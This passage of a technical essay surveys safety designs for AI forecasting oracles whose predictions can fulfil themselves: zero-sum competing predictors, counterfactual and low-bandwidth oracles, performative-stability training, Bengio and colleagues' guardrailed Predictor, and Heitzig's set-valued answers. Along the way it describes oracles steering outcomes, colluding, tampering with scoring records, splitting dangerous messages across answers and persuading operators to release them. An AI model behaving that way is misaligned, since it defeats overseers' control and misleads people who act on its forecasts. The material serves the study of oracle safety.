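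The rule also deals with overly optimistic forecasts. Suppose both predictors claim that only 5% would die without extra care, so the hospital withholds it. One predictor can correct its forecast to 90% without changing the decision, because the hospital still believes the other's 5%. The correction earns it 0.85², or about 0.72. Since one predictor would gain by changing its forecast, no false forecast that leads to the wrong choice can be a Nash equilibrium.

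Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the chooser takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and both predictors forecast that option's outcome honestly. Among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, ignoring unimportant added terms that depend solely on the rival's forecasts. Hudson concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

Because always believing the more favourable forecast may seem reckless, a chooser with two predictors can average their forecasts instead, provided its preferences meet a condition that most models of rational choice assume. With three predictors, averaging can fail. Suppose the best treatment has a 20% risk of death and the alternative has a 30% risk, but all three predictors forecast 90% for the best treatment and 30% for the alternative. Even if one switches to 0% for the best treatment and 100% for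 the alternative, the averages are 60% and about 53%, so the hospital still picks the alternative. The *Joint Scoring Rules* preprint suggests occasionally leaving one randomly chosen predictor out of the average, which makes averaging work again.

The predictors have less reason to be accurate about options the chooser rejects. A predictor gains nothing by lying about a rejected option, but it also loses nothing unless the lie is large enough for its rival to gain by getting that option chosen. If the chooser wants accurate forecasts for several options, it can choose at random among those it would accept if it knew the truth. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires the chooser to take a terrible option.

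### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight options, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated chooser with random preferences usually took options that looked good to it based on the forecasts.

The predictors were trained on the logarithmic score, and the training calculation included each forecast's effect on the chooser's decision, which gave them a direct incentive to steer it. Without any intervention, they became the most accurate about whichever option the chooser took. Their accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and from that point the chooser's results stopped improving. The steering reinforced itself, because the worse a predictor's forecast for an option was, the more it gained from discouraging that option.

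Zero-sum training prevented this. In one version, each predictor competed against a frozen copy of itself, which made identical forecasts. In another, the two sets of forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off, so they differed slightly. In both versions, accuracy across all options and the chooser's results both kept improving.

A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competition with an identical copy was about as effective at reducing the steering as training in which forecasts could not affect the choice. The two methods are nearly the same calculation, because identical copies get equal scores, which cancel whichever option the chooser takes. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked faster and removed more of the steering. Hudson suggests that small differences help because the more accurate predictor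 gains when the neglected option is chosen.

The results barely changed when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more predictors or first trained them on historical data. The results support the argument about incentives, but the simulated decision-maker was simple. The competing predictors also came from the same network, so the experiments barely tested what happens when competing predictors have different information.

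### When one predictor knows more

The proof assumes that both predictors have access to the true probabilities. If the second one instead has no medical knowledge and answers 50% to everything, its expected squared error is 0.25 for either option, so subtracting it leaves the informed predictor's original incentive unchanged.

If the hospital averages the forecasts and the informed predictor is honest, the averages are 35% with extra care and 70% without, so the hospital gives the extra care. The informed predictor then expects to gain 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it instead claims 95% with extra care, that average rises to 72.5%, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected gain rises to 0.16.

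A similar problem arises when a rival has good information about some options but not others, because the better-informed predictor gains by steering people towards the options its rival has the least information about. If both predictors lack the same information, that does not by itself reward steering, because they make the same error and the errors cancel.

Using two copies of one model gives both predictors the same knowledge, but the incentive to be honest then depends on each copy treating the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy reasons that the other will give the same answer it does, it expects a score of zero for every answer and gains nothing by being honest. Training against a frozen copy holds the other forecast fixed during each update, but does not guarantee that a capable model will treat it as fixed after release.

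### Collusion

Two predictors cannot raise or lower their combined score by colluding, because it is always zero. If both claim that extra care is useless, each scores zero, just as they would if both were honest.

Predictors that cared only about their scores would break such an agreement, since either could gain about 0.56 by telling the truth. But if both had another reason to want the care withheld, they could keep lying without losing any points. Training would discourage this only if one of them sometimes made a more honest prediction, perhaps through random variation, and was rewarded for it. A third predictor with no part in the agreement would be a better safeguard, if the hospital used its predictions.

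### Reactions that are not on the list

Competition over listed options works only if the list covers the ways a forecast can change the outcome. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks about nearby restaurants but doesn't specify the dishes. A forecast that the meal will disappoint may lead the diner to order something cheap, so the forecast influences the meal even though the restaurant is fixed.

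More detailed options reduce this problem without requiring too many comparisons. The diner can split the options into two groups, compare the forecasts for each, keep the better group, and repeat. About 20 comparisons would be enough for a million options. With a good enough predictor, the diner could first ask which meal they will choose, then compare only that meal with all the others as a group.

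A longer list does not help when other people also read the forecasts. Suppose two predictors compete over whether the charity appeal will reach its target, and donors follow whichever forecast is higher. If one predictor honestly forecasts 70%, a rival that exaggerates loses when donors react weakly, as it does when forecasts are compared in a group during training.

But with a slope of 0.8, a rival that predicts 100% raises the chance to 94% and wins. The charity could not have prevented this by listing its own options, because the reaction came from the donors.

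## Asking about a world in which nobody reads the answer, and limiting the possible answers

A forecast that neither the charity nor its donors ever saw could not change what people gave, but it would also be useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed rewarding an oracle as though nobody would read its answers, while letting people read almost all of them. They call this design a *counterfactual oracle*.

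The design is based on the pessimistic assumptions that the system may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in that position would give the dangerous answer, so the design has to remove the reason for giving it.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Suppose a company's owner asks about next year's profit. The oracle produces an answer o, and the machine stores it out of sight. A random draw then decides whether anyone will read it. With a small probability, say 1%, nobody ever does, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*. In that case, an automated system waits until the year is over, looks up the actual profit F, and gives the oracle a score S(F, o). In the other 99% of cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators switch it off before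 the owner reads the answer.

Let I_E equal 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

I_E × S(F, o).

The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score when one happens. The draw is random, so the oracle can't affect that probability and can only try to raise the expected score. In an erasure nobody has read the answer o, so F doesn't depend on it. A proper score rewards honesty under this condition, so the oracle's best answer is the baseline, which is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward for every answer by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

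The forecast of £0 earned a perfect score because the owner read it, gave up and closed his company. In an erasure, he never reads the forecast and carries on, so its expected squared error is about 10.9 billion, compared with 900 million for a forecast of his usual £100,000.

*Causal influence diagrams*, which use arrows to show what affects what, give another way to see this. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that an ordinary oracle's answer affects the state of the world, which in turn affects the oracle's reward. If people read a counterfactual oracle's answer, its reward is fixed at zero, so the state of the world doesn't affect the reward. If nobody reads the answer, the answer doesn't affect the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do it. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks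 with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw the design as two parallel worlds, one where people read the answer and one that determines the reward. They expect the same idea to help with many other incentive problems.

The design doesn't restrict how much the oracle can report. It can answer many questions at once and earn the sum of the scores, or name the most likely of several outcomes along with its probability. Suppose next year's profit has a 50% chance of being average, a 30% chance of being high and a 20% chance of being low. Under one score that Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula allows, the expected score for an honest answer is the square of the probability, so the oracle names "average", which earns 0.25, rather than "high" (0.09) or "low" (0.04). If people read the answers before scoring, the same score would reward the oracle for making one outcome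 certain.

### Twenty-six companies and a toy world

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on the fictional companies described earlier, whose profits become 70% of the baseline plus 60% of any prediction that people read. The 26 companies had baseline profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. The researchers trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profit of whichever company they named, using only erasures as training data.

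The network's error in erasures fell to zero. When people read the predictions, the error stayed above zero because the network was still predicting the baseline and profits ended up 30% higher. If the questions cover all the companies equally, the mean squared error settles at about 19.

For the company with a baseline of 6, the counterfactual oracle's prediction is wrong by 1.8 but raises the profit by only 1.8. The self-confirming prediction of 10.5 would be right but raise the profit by 4.5. The experiment mainly confirms the algebra, since the network had only 26 numbers to learn and no way to manipulate anyone.

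The fourth oracle in Armstrong's toy world of 2019 follows the same principle. In one round out of ten, the simulation replaces the oracle's output with 0 before the world receives it. The oracle averages the outcomes of those rounds and ignores the rest. The average outcome after a 0 is 1, so its predictions converge to 1. The first oracle used the same averaging rule and converged to 4 or −5. The fourth oracle gains nothing by outputting 2.5, the cheating point, because cheating works only if the world receives 2.5, and in every scored round the world receives 0.

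When the world receives the prediction of 1, the outcome averages 2, and the expected loss is 2. That is worse than the loss of 1 for the oracle that tried 11 values, but much better than the first oracle's 16 or 9. The result also depends on what replaces the answer. If the simulation had used 3 instead of 0, the oracle would have converged to about 4.3. In real life, the natural replacement is no answer at all, but people who expected a forecast and didn't get one might put off a decision, and the oracle would then be predicting the results of the delay.

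### Accurate about the wrong world

Heitzig objects that the question assumes nobody reads the answer, but anyone who uses the answer has read it, and knew when asking that they would. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, the forecast describes a different world from the one they are in. A participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, an online discussion of the design, similarly warned that the predictions could be "arbitrarily wrong", depending on how many people read them and how strongly they react.

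The counterfactual oracle's error is the amount by which announcing the baseline shifts the outcome, written d earlier. For the donor who moves his gift slightly towards £0, the oracle predicts £1,000,000 and he gives £999,000. The only self-confirming prediction was £0, so most charities would prefer the slightly wrong answer. For the owner who ignores ordinary forecasts, d is zero and the prediction of £100,000 is correct whether or not anyone reads it.

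A large error can also be harmless, as with the intensive care patients whose risk of death falls from 90% to 20% with extra care, and for whom no forecast could be correct. If doctors give extra care only when a forecast prompts them, a counterfactual oracle forecasts 90%. The doctors act, and 20% of the patients die. The forecast is 70 points above the actual death rate, but it is the correct risk without extra care, which is what the doctors needed to know.

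The traffic app's users would be less satisfied with a counterfactual oracle. It predicts that the country road will take 20 minutes, which would be true if nobody had seen the prediction, but the drive takes them 32. They wanted to know how long the journey would take after everyone had read the forecast. Heitzig's objection therefore matters most when other people react strongly to a prediction and their reactions affect the reader.

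Operators could try to correct the answer themselves. By comparing outcomes after erasures with outcomes after published answers, they can learn that profits come out 30% above the forecast when it is published. But if they publish a corrected forecast of 7.8 for the company with a baseline of 6, its profit rises to 8.88. Each further correction raises the profit again, and the forecasts converge to 10.5, so the operators reach the self-confirming prediction by hand even though the oracle did not search for it.

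### The erasures have to be real

An automated system must be able to work out the right answer after an erasure, which limits the questions people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure happens. Asking an oracle to propose a new treatment is harder, because after an erasure nobody knows what it proposed.

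Erasing answers also has drawbacks. A hospital that hides 1% of its forecasts causes as many extra deaths as one that gives 1% of patients the worse-looking treatment to keep an adviser honest. At that rate, the oracle gets only about 100 scored answers from 10,000 questions, and each forecast of yearly profits takes a year to score.

Operators will want to exempt the questions they care about most from the draw. But if the oracle can tell that a question is exempt, it has no incentive to be accurate, because it earns zero whatever it answers. The draw therefore has to cover important questions, and the oracle must be unable to predict the result.

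The zero reward can also cause trouble in training. One participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* worried that the many zeros would mislead the learning algorithm. If the score is minus the squared error, for example, zero is the highest possible score, so an answer that nobody has yet scored looks perfect. Another participant suggested skipping the update whenever people read the answer, which avoids this problem.

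The same discussion suggested training the oracle on past data first and using erasures to keep it up to date. Paul Christiano made a related proposal in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally collect data, train a system and then deploy it, but the data can go out of date or contain patterns that don't hold in later cases. He suggests continuing to train the system on a random sample of live cases, chosen after it has answered. Because the system can't tell which cases will be in the sample, it can't behave well only on those.

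*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the erasures occur only inside the oracle's model. In reality, people always read the answer, but the oracle picks the one that would score best in an imagined world where they see a blank screen. This avoids the need to withhold forecasts. However, if the screen is never actually blank, the oracle has no direct record of what people do when it is.

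One way to estimate what would happen if nobody read the answer is to look at occasions when people read the answer to a different question. An owner who reads a rainfall forecast learns nothing about his profit, so his behaviour that day is some guide to what he would do without a profit forecast. The paper treats Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures, in which the answer is deleted before anyone reads it, as experiments that supply the missing data directly. Without them, nobody can check whether the oracle has correctly predicted what happens when its answer goes unread.

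### Other forecasts leak influence back in

After an erasure, the owner still wants to know his profit, so he may ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle could anticipate it. Its best answer would then be the profit it expects if only its own answer is hidden, and people would still be reacting to the second oracle's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers the rule hard to enforce because operators will want all their questions answered and may rephrase one that went unanswered. Answers to related questions can also reveal the hidden answer.

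The same post describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its own forecast but people did see the other's. The two forecasts can then be consistent with each other only if they are self-confirming.

The company with a baseline of 6 shows how this happens. Suppose two counterfactual oracles forecast its profit, each with its own 1% chance of an erasure, and the public reacts to whatever it sees. If both start at 6, profit is 7.8 when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because people have still read the second oracle's 6. The first oracle then raises its forecast to 7.8. With that forecast public, profit is 8.88 when the second oracle's answer is hidden, so the second oracle raises its forecast too. This continues until both forecasts settle at about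 10.4, slightly below the self-confirming prediction of 10.5 because, on rare occasions, both answers are hidden.

A single draw that hid both answers at the same time would bring both forecasts back to 6. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that separate developers would have to coordinate on this. Two laboratories might manage it, but thousands of people privately asking similar systems the same question would find it much harder, since hiding one person's answer would leave the others in circulation.

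*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also considers asking about a world where the oracle doesn't exist. People there would still want forecasts and might build another oracle, which would bring the problem back. A world where nobody could build oracles would avoid this, but forecasts about it might be of little use because it would be so different from ours, and nobody can run that world to score the answers. The post's more practical suggestion is to imagine that a simple system with fixed probabilities has replaced the oracle. People there would still get a forecast, but the oracle would have no influence over it.

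### What the trained system might do instead

The mathematics describes an oracle that maximises its expected reward for one question, but training might produce a system that does well in erasures for some other reason. One system might treat the outcome as beyond its control and try to match it. Another might try to make its answer and the recorded outcome agree by any available means, including tampering with the record. The two would give the same answers in every erasure where tampering was impossible, so they could not be told apart by their scores.

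Alex Turner raised a version of this concern in the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. He objected that a physical system computes the score, and that a capable oracle might interfere with that system. The reply was that a program which only compares a stored answer with an independently recorded outcome should be much harder to attack than a human reader. That seems right, but the post's author came to think the remaining problem was harder than expected. The designers need a system that ignores its influence on the outcome even if it discovers that it has some, and this is a rather unnatural thing for a capable predictor to learn.

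A system that also optimizes its scores on later questions has an even simpler incentive to manipulate people. If it gives a false answer today, it loses points only if an erasure hides the answer. In the other 99% of cases, people act on the false answer, which might make later questions easier to predict. Making erasures rarer doesn't discourage this much, because it reduces today's expected loss and the expected later gains in about the same proportion. The design therefore works only if the oracle optimizes its score on one question at a time, and experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed that selection among learners can undermine this even when the basic training step optimizes only for present reward.

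The same post lists other risks. For instance, an oracle that expects a hostile group to take control of its scoring might give answers that the group would reward. This requires a far more capable system than today's forecasters, and it concerns misuse of the scoring rather than self-confirmation itself. The incentive argument is stronger for a forecaster with modest abilities, a secure scoring program and no rival forecasts in circulation.

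Even then, people read almost every answer, so an answer that happened to be dangerous could still do harm. Some participants in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* worried that an oracle trying answers at random early in training might produce a message that persuaded people to release it. Others thought the chance of this was negligible.

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, guards against dangerous messages by choosing only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". To allow a longer list, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. An answer chosen from a list of 32 carries five bits of information, while an arbitrary eight-letter string like SUPERINT needs about 38.

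The list and the reward together define the question. Suppose the list contains the names of companies, and the reward is

(n − r) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the chosen company's share price performance over the following week. Choosing the best performer earns 1 and choosing the worst earns 0, so the oracle is in effect answering the question of which share will do best. Each reward must depend on one answer only. Otherwise the oracle could spell out a dangerous message over a series of answers that each look safe.

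People read the answer before the oracle receives its score, so self-confirmation is possible again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the announcement, or at least questions that are *top answer preserving*. For these questions, the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing is still the best one to give when people will hear it.

For example, suppose share A would rise by 5%, B by 4% and C by 1% without an announcement, and naming a share makes it rise further. The table gives the oracle's reward for naming each one.

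| Extra rise for the named share | Naming A | Naming B | Naming C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 points | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the extra rise is 0.5 points, A is still the only best answer, so the condition holds. If it is 2 points, naming B would do equally well, and if it is 10 points, the oracle can make any of the three come first. Armstrong and O'Rourke think such questions are the worst to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it. The designers can't tell whether a question is safe without knowing how far an announcement moves prices and how close the leading shares are, which is much of what they wanted the oracle to tell them.

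Shortening the list of possible answers doesn't rule out self-confirming predictions. An answer chosen from 11 profit forecasts, from £0 to £200,000 in steps of £20,000, carries less than four bits, which is too little for a hidden message. But the list still includes the £0 forecast that closes the company. Likewise, the toy-world oracle limited to 11 values didn't find the cheating point, but it often settled on a self-confirming prediction.

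The designers could remove £0 from the list. That would protect an owner who closes his company only after a forecast below £20,000, but he would get no warning if his profit really were about to disappear. The designers would also have to know in advance which answers provoke drastic reactions. A shorter list could be worse. If the oracle can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the company will survive the year, a "no" may be enough to make the owner close it.

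Low-bandwidth oracles can also help with questions that have no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with a random project from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. People may even judge this subjectively. But if the judges or the researchers know which project the oracle picked, they may treat it more favourably, making the recommendation partly self-confirming. Hiding the choice from them would reduce this effect.

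### Several oracles with short answers

Some questions need a longer answer than the designers consider safe. Suppose they trust messages of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle would choose from only 32 messages, but together they could produce any of 1,024, some of which may be dangerous.

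If the designers can judge only the complete message, two oracles might each write half of a message that persuades people to release them both. The oracles have no joint reward to pursue if the designers can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend splitting a question only where people can verify each part before moving on to the next.

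Self-confirmation can also arise between oracles that give separate, harmless-looking answers to different people. Suppose a company survives if either its owner or its bank stays confident in it, and otherwise fails. One oracle tells the owner whether the company will survive, and another tells the bank. The company survives if both answer "yes" and fails if both answer "no", so either pair of answers would be correct. Each answer is a single bit, and nobody can verify the owner's answer before the bank needs its own.

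## Training without feedback from outcomes, and rules for choosing among correct answers

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing people because nobody reads the answers that count towards its score. Developers can also remove the reward for influencing people while letting them read every answer. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that treat each outcome as fixed when improving the prediction, even though the prediction helped cause it.

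### Holding the outcome fixed

In the charity example, the appeal's chance of success is 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7), where p is the published forecast. An oracle that maximises the quadratic score forecasts about 77%, which makes the true chance 71.3%. If the chance were fixed at 71.3%, the best forecast would also be 71.3%, because a proper score gives the true probability the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome. But publishing 71.3% makes the chance 70.3%, and publishing 70.3% makes it 70.1%. Repeating this process moves the forecast towards 70%, the only correct answer.

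The forecasts that this procedure leaves unchanged are the performatively stable ones, and under any strictly proper score they are exactly the self-confirming ones.

Calculus shows what has changed. When the forecast's influence counts, the derivative of the expected squared error is

2(p − f(p)) − 2f′(p)(p − ½).

The term containing the slope f′(p) is the reward for making the outcome more predictable. Holding the outcome fixed removes this term and leaves 2(p − f(p)), which is zero only when the forecast is correct.

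Ordinary training on recorded outcomes automatically ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome, because it calculates how the error would change if the forecast moved and the recorded outcome stayed the same. But some reinforcement learning methods try various forecasts and reinforce those that scored well, including any that did so partly by making the event easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues give Q-learning and policy gradients as examples. A developer who switches to such a method on live questions could therefore bring back the reward for influence without changing the scoring rule.

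The forecaster can move only part of the way towards the probability that results from each forecast. Anna comes to the party with probability 1 − p when the forecast is p, so full corrections starting at 30% alternate between 30% and 70% forever. If each update instead moves the forecast a tenth of the way, it goes from 30% to 34%, then to 37.2%, and gradually approaches 50%.

When a question has several correct answers, the forecaster's starting point determines which one it reaches, as with the newspaper forecasting bank runs. If a developer first trains the forecaster on records from before anyone published forecasts, it will start near the baseline. If 40% of the banks in those records suffered runs, the published forecasts will fall towards 10%. If the records come from a crisis in which 70% suffered runs, the forecasts will rise towards 90%, and accurate forecasting will make the crisis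 worse.

Oesterheld and colleagues think such an oracle could be safer than one that maximises its score, because it reports its true beliefs and does not choose among correct answers to serve a goal. This removes a motive for causing a bank run, but the oracle's prediction may still cause one by accident.

The same separation could exist inside a single system. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a game in which one player chooses a report p to match a belief q, and the other chooses the belief q to match f(p). The game is in equilibrium only when p = q = f(p). But if the reporting player moves first and anticipates how the belief will respond, it does best by choosing the report with the highest expected score, so it again has an incentive to steer the outcome. A model trained only on historical data might play the harmless version of this game, matching its report to its world model without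 taking the report's effects into account.

Large prediction markets can work similarly. If no trader has much influence, each has little reason to bet in order to change the outcome, and the market's forecast ends up close to self-confirming.

These results depend on developers holding the outcome fixed everywhere, so they can't choose among training methods by total score on live questions. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that training may never converge, and that on new questions a trained model may optimize for a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

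### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

All these methods still feed the results of published forecasts back into training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing this feedback within each training run. In its Scientist AI design, a Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed dataset, and separate code, called the Scaffold, selects what to publish.

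The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from some initial assumptions and the data. The dataset distinguishes observations from claims. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society made a statement about the Earth, without treating the statement as true. It would presumably record an old forecast of a bank run the same way, as evidence that somebody made the forecast.

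Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of what publishing its answers would cause. The ban also applies when developers choose among saved versions of the model. Later outcomes may enter a larger dataset for the next training run, but only as ordinary observations. If those observations include the published forecasts, the next Predictor can learn how people reacted to them. Armstrong's averaging oracle, by contrast, recorded outcomes without accounting for its own part in causing them.

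The Predictor must also treat its own published answer as an *intervention*, a change made from outside, and not as evidence. Suppose an oracle usually forecasts zero profit only when a company is in trouble, so that a forecast of £0 gives people reason to suspect trouble. Setting the forecast to £0 does not create a fault in the company's products. It only changes what the owner and other readers do next. This intervention, written do(forecast = £0) in research on causation, may change the Predictor's estimates of later events but not of earlier ones.

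Treating the forecast as an intervention rules out the reasoning of the engineer in the Predict-O-Matic story, who concluded that an event must be certain once an infallible machine has predicted it. Under this treatment, announcing an event makes it more likely only through people's reactions to the announcement.

The Predictor can therefore estimate f(p) for each possible announcement p. These estimates are well defined whether the question has zero, one or several correct answers. The Scaffold then looks for a p that equals the estimated f(p). If it finds several, it chooses among them using criteria that people wrote in advance and can audit, such as a lower predicted chance of a specified harm. In the bank example, if the criteria counted a run as harm, the Scaffold would publish 10% instead of 60% or 90%. If no correct answer exists, it can publish the p that is closest to its estimated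 f(p).

### Withholding an answer

The Scaffold can also publish nothing. A guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the Scaffold publishes the answer with the chance if it doesn't. It measures both in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a bank has a 10% chance of a run without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of 90% would raise that chance to 90%, the log-odds rise from about −2.2 to 2.2. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold that the designers set.

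The guardrail could help the charity in the stingy donor example, where the only correct prediction was £0. If the designers counted a lost donation as harm, the guardrail would withhold the prediction and the donor would hand over his original cheque for £1,000,000.

The rule for questions with no correct answer, which is to choose the answer closest to being correct, is less reassuring. In the example of intensive care patients who get extra care only if their forecast risk of death is above 70%, the rule selects a forecast of 70%, the same one that an oracle maximising its score would announce. The patients then get no extra care, and 90% of them die.

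The guardrail might not rule out the 70% forecast. If doctors also give no extra care when they receive no forecast, 90% of the patients would die either way, so publishing 70% does no more harm than withholding it. To save more patients, the designers would have to let the Scaffold prioritize reducing deaths over reducing error. It could then publish 71%, which would prompt the extra care and cut the risk to 20%, although the forecast would be 51 points too high.

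Bengio and colleagues say their analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and that cases where silence is risky need separate treatment. For example, a forecaster that usually publishes but suddenly withholds its forecast for one bank may frighten depositors as much as a bad forecast would.

### How far the safety argument goes

A predictor can steer events without making an incorrect forecast. Bengio and colleagues show this with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor publishes a chance between 25% and 75% that the number will move up, that becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor biased towards 10 could forecast 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. Starting from 0, the number would reach 10 after 20 steps on average, and the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated.

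Bengio and colleagues try to exclude this with a formal condition called *consequence-invariance*. Roughly, if two possible futures are mirror images and the initial assumptions treat them as equally likely, training must not favour either. A predictor that respected the same symmetry would have to forecast 50% when the number is 0. If it pushed the number up at −5, it would have to push it down equally hard at 5, so it couldn't drive the number towards 10 from both sides of 0.

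It could still drive the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the condition is hard to test by observing a system's behaviour. They require the training process to meet the condition, but not every predictor it produces, because an imperfect predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors.

Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose published answers raise the risk of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, even with the guardrail in place. The chance is at most

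C × R.

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in any group.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for safety, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 Predictors would make all 10,000. They stress that these numbers are illustrative. Real errors often have a common cause, so the true share could be far larger. They argue that C is also small, because nothing in training favours the dangerous Predictors.

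Multiplying the two factors in the proof is easy, but nobody can directly compute either one in practice. The argument also assumes that an ideal Predictor behind the guardrail would itself be safe, and that nobody has chosen the data to produce a harmful result. Bengio and colleagues describe what the data labelling must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it. They leave out misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, and interactions between several Predictors. Such interactions matter here because two counterfactual oracles that forecast the same company can lead each other close to a self-confirming answer.

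The theorem has a more basic gap for self-confirming predictions, because it concerns only harms that require a Predictor to make many errors or very large ones. A forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run can cause a disaster on its own without containing any error. The Scaffold and the guardrail protect against such a forecast, but only if the designers included bank runs among the harms.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

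A list of harms may not help with the founder who asks about her startup. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if the oracle gave it, and a failed startup might not be on any such list. Heitzig proposes a rule that needs no list. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, and the rule determines which set, so the oracle has no choice of answer.

This requires a definition of a correct set. If a set is correct whenever announcing it produces a probability inside it, then the set containing just 10% and the set containing just 90% are both correct, and the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0% to 100% is always correct too. Readers may also narrow the answer down. If the oracle announces "10% to 90%", the founder might decide that 80% to 90% is more plausible and act on that.

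Heitzig therefore requires the set C to contain exactly the probabilities that can result when a reader adopts some part of it:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here C′ is the part of C that the reader adopts, and f(C′) is the probability of success after the reader acts on it. The empty set counts as a part and stands for receiving no answer, so C always contains the baseline probability of success without an answer. At least one such set C always exists, and the oracle reports the smallest one, which lies inside all the others. If people don't react to the announcement, this set contains only the baseline probability.

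For the startup, Heitzig sets the baseline at 40%. After the oracle announces a single probability p, the chance of success becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

This gives correct answers at 10%, 80% and 90%, with 80% as the unstable one. If the oracle announces several values, only the lowest and highest matter. With m as their midpoint and w as the distance between them, the chance becomes

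(1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

A wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome back towards 40%.

The smallest set is built step by step. With no answer, the chance is 40%, so 40% belongs to the set. A founder who reads 40% has a 31% chance, so 31% belongs too. A founder who then adopts 31% alone has a 23% chance, and one who keeps both 31% and 40% in mind has a 27% chance, so 23% and 27% also belong. Continuing this way gives every probability from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%.

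The result includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because the process starts at 40%, below the tipping point at 80%, and never reaches the better outcomes. Heitzig also proposes an even-handed version, the smallest correct set that contains the baseline and each individual probability that is a correct answer. For the startup, this set is the whole interval from 10% to 90%.

The table shows how each announcement would affect the startup. Heitzig gives the result for the even-handed interval, and the figure for the smallest set follows from the formula.

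| Announcement | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| Smallest set, between 10% and 40% | 22% |
| Even-handed interval, 10% to 90% | 41% |

The rule gives the system no opportunity to favour an outcome, but the smallest set nearly halves the founder's startup's chance of success compared with making no prediction.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

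A set with scattered points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals. He proves that the answer then takes a simple form under two conditions. The first is that the reaction g to a single forecast is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. The second is that announcing a set never produces an outcome outside the range its individual values would produce.

The smallest correct interval then runs from the baseline to the self-confirming answer that repeated correction would reach from there. It has to contain the baseline a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on, as well as the limit of this sequence. Under the two conditions, it doesn't need to extend any further. For the startup, the sequence is 40%, 31%, 23%, 17%, 14%, 12%, falling towards 10%, so the interval is 10% to 40%.

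The startup example breaks the second condition for some announcements. Announcing "95% to 100%" gives a chance of 92.7%, although announcing either 95% or 100% alone would give at least 93.3%. But every announcement between 10% and 40% produces an outcome within that interval, so a direct check still gives 10% to 40%.

The theorem makes the method practical. If the oracle uses whole percentages, there are 101 possible values and about 2.5 × 10^30 possible sets of them, but only 5,151 of those sets are intervals. When the conditions hold, the oracle needs to follow only one sequence of numbers.

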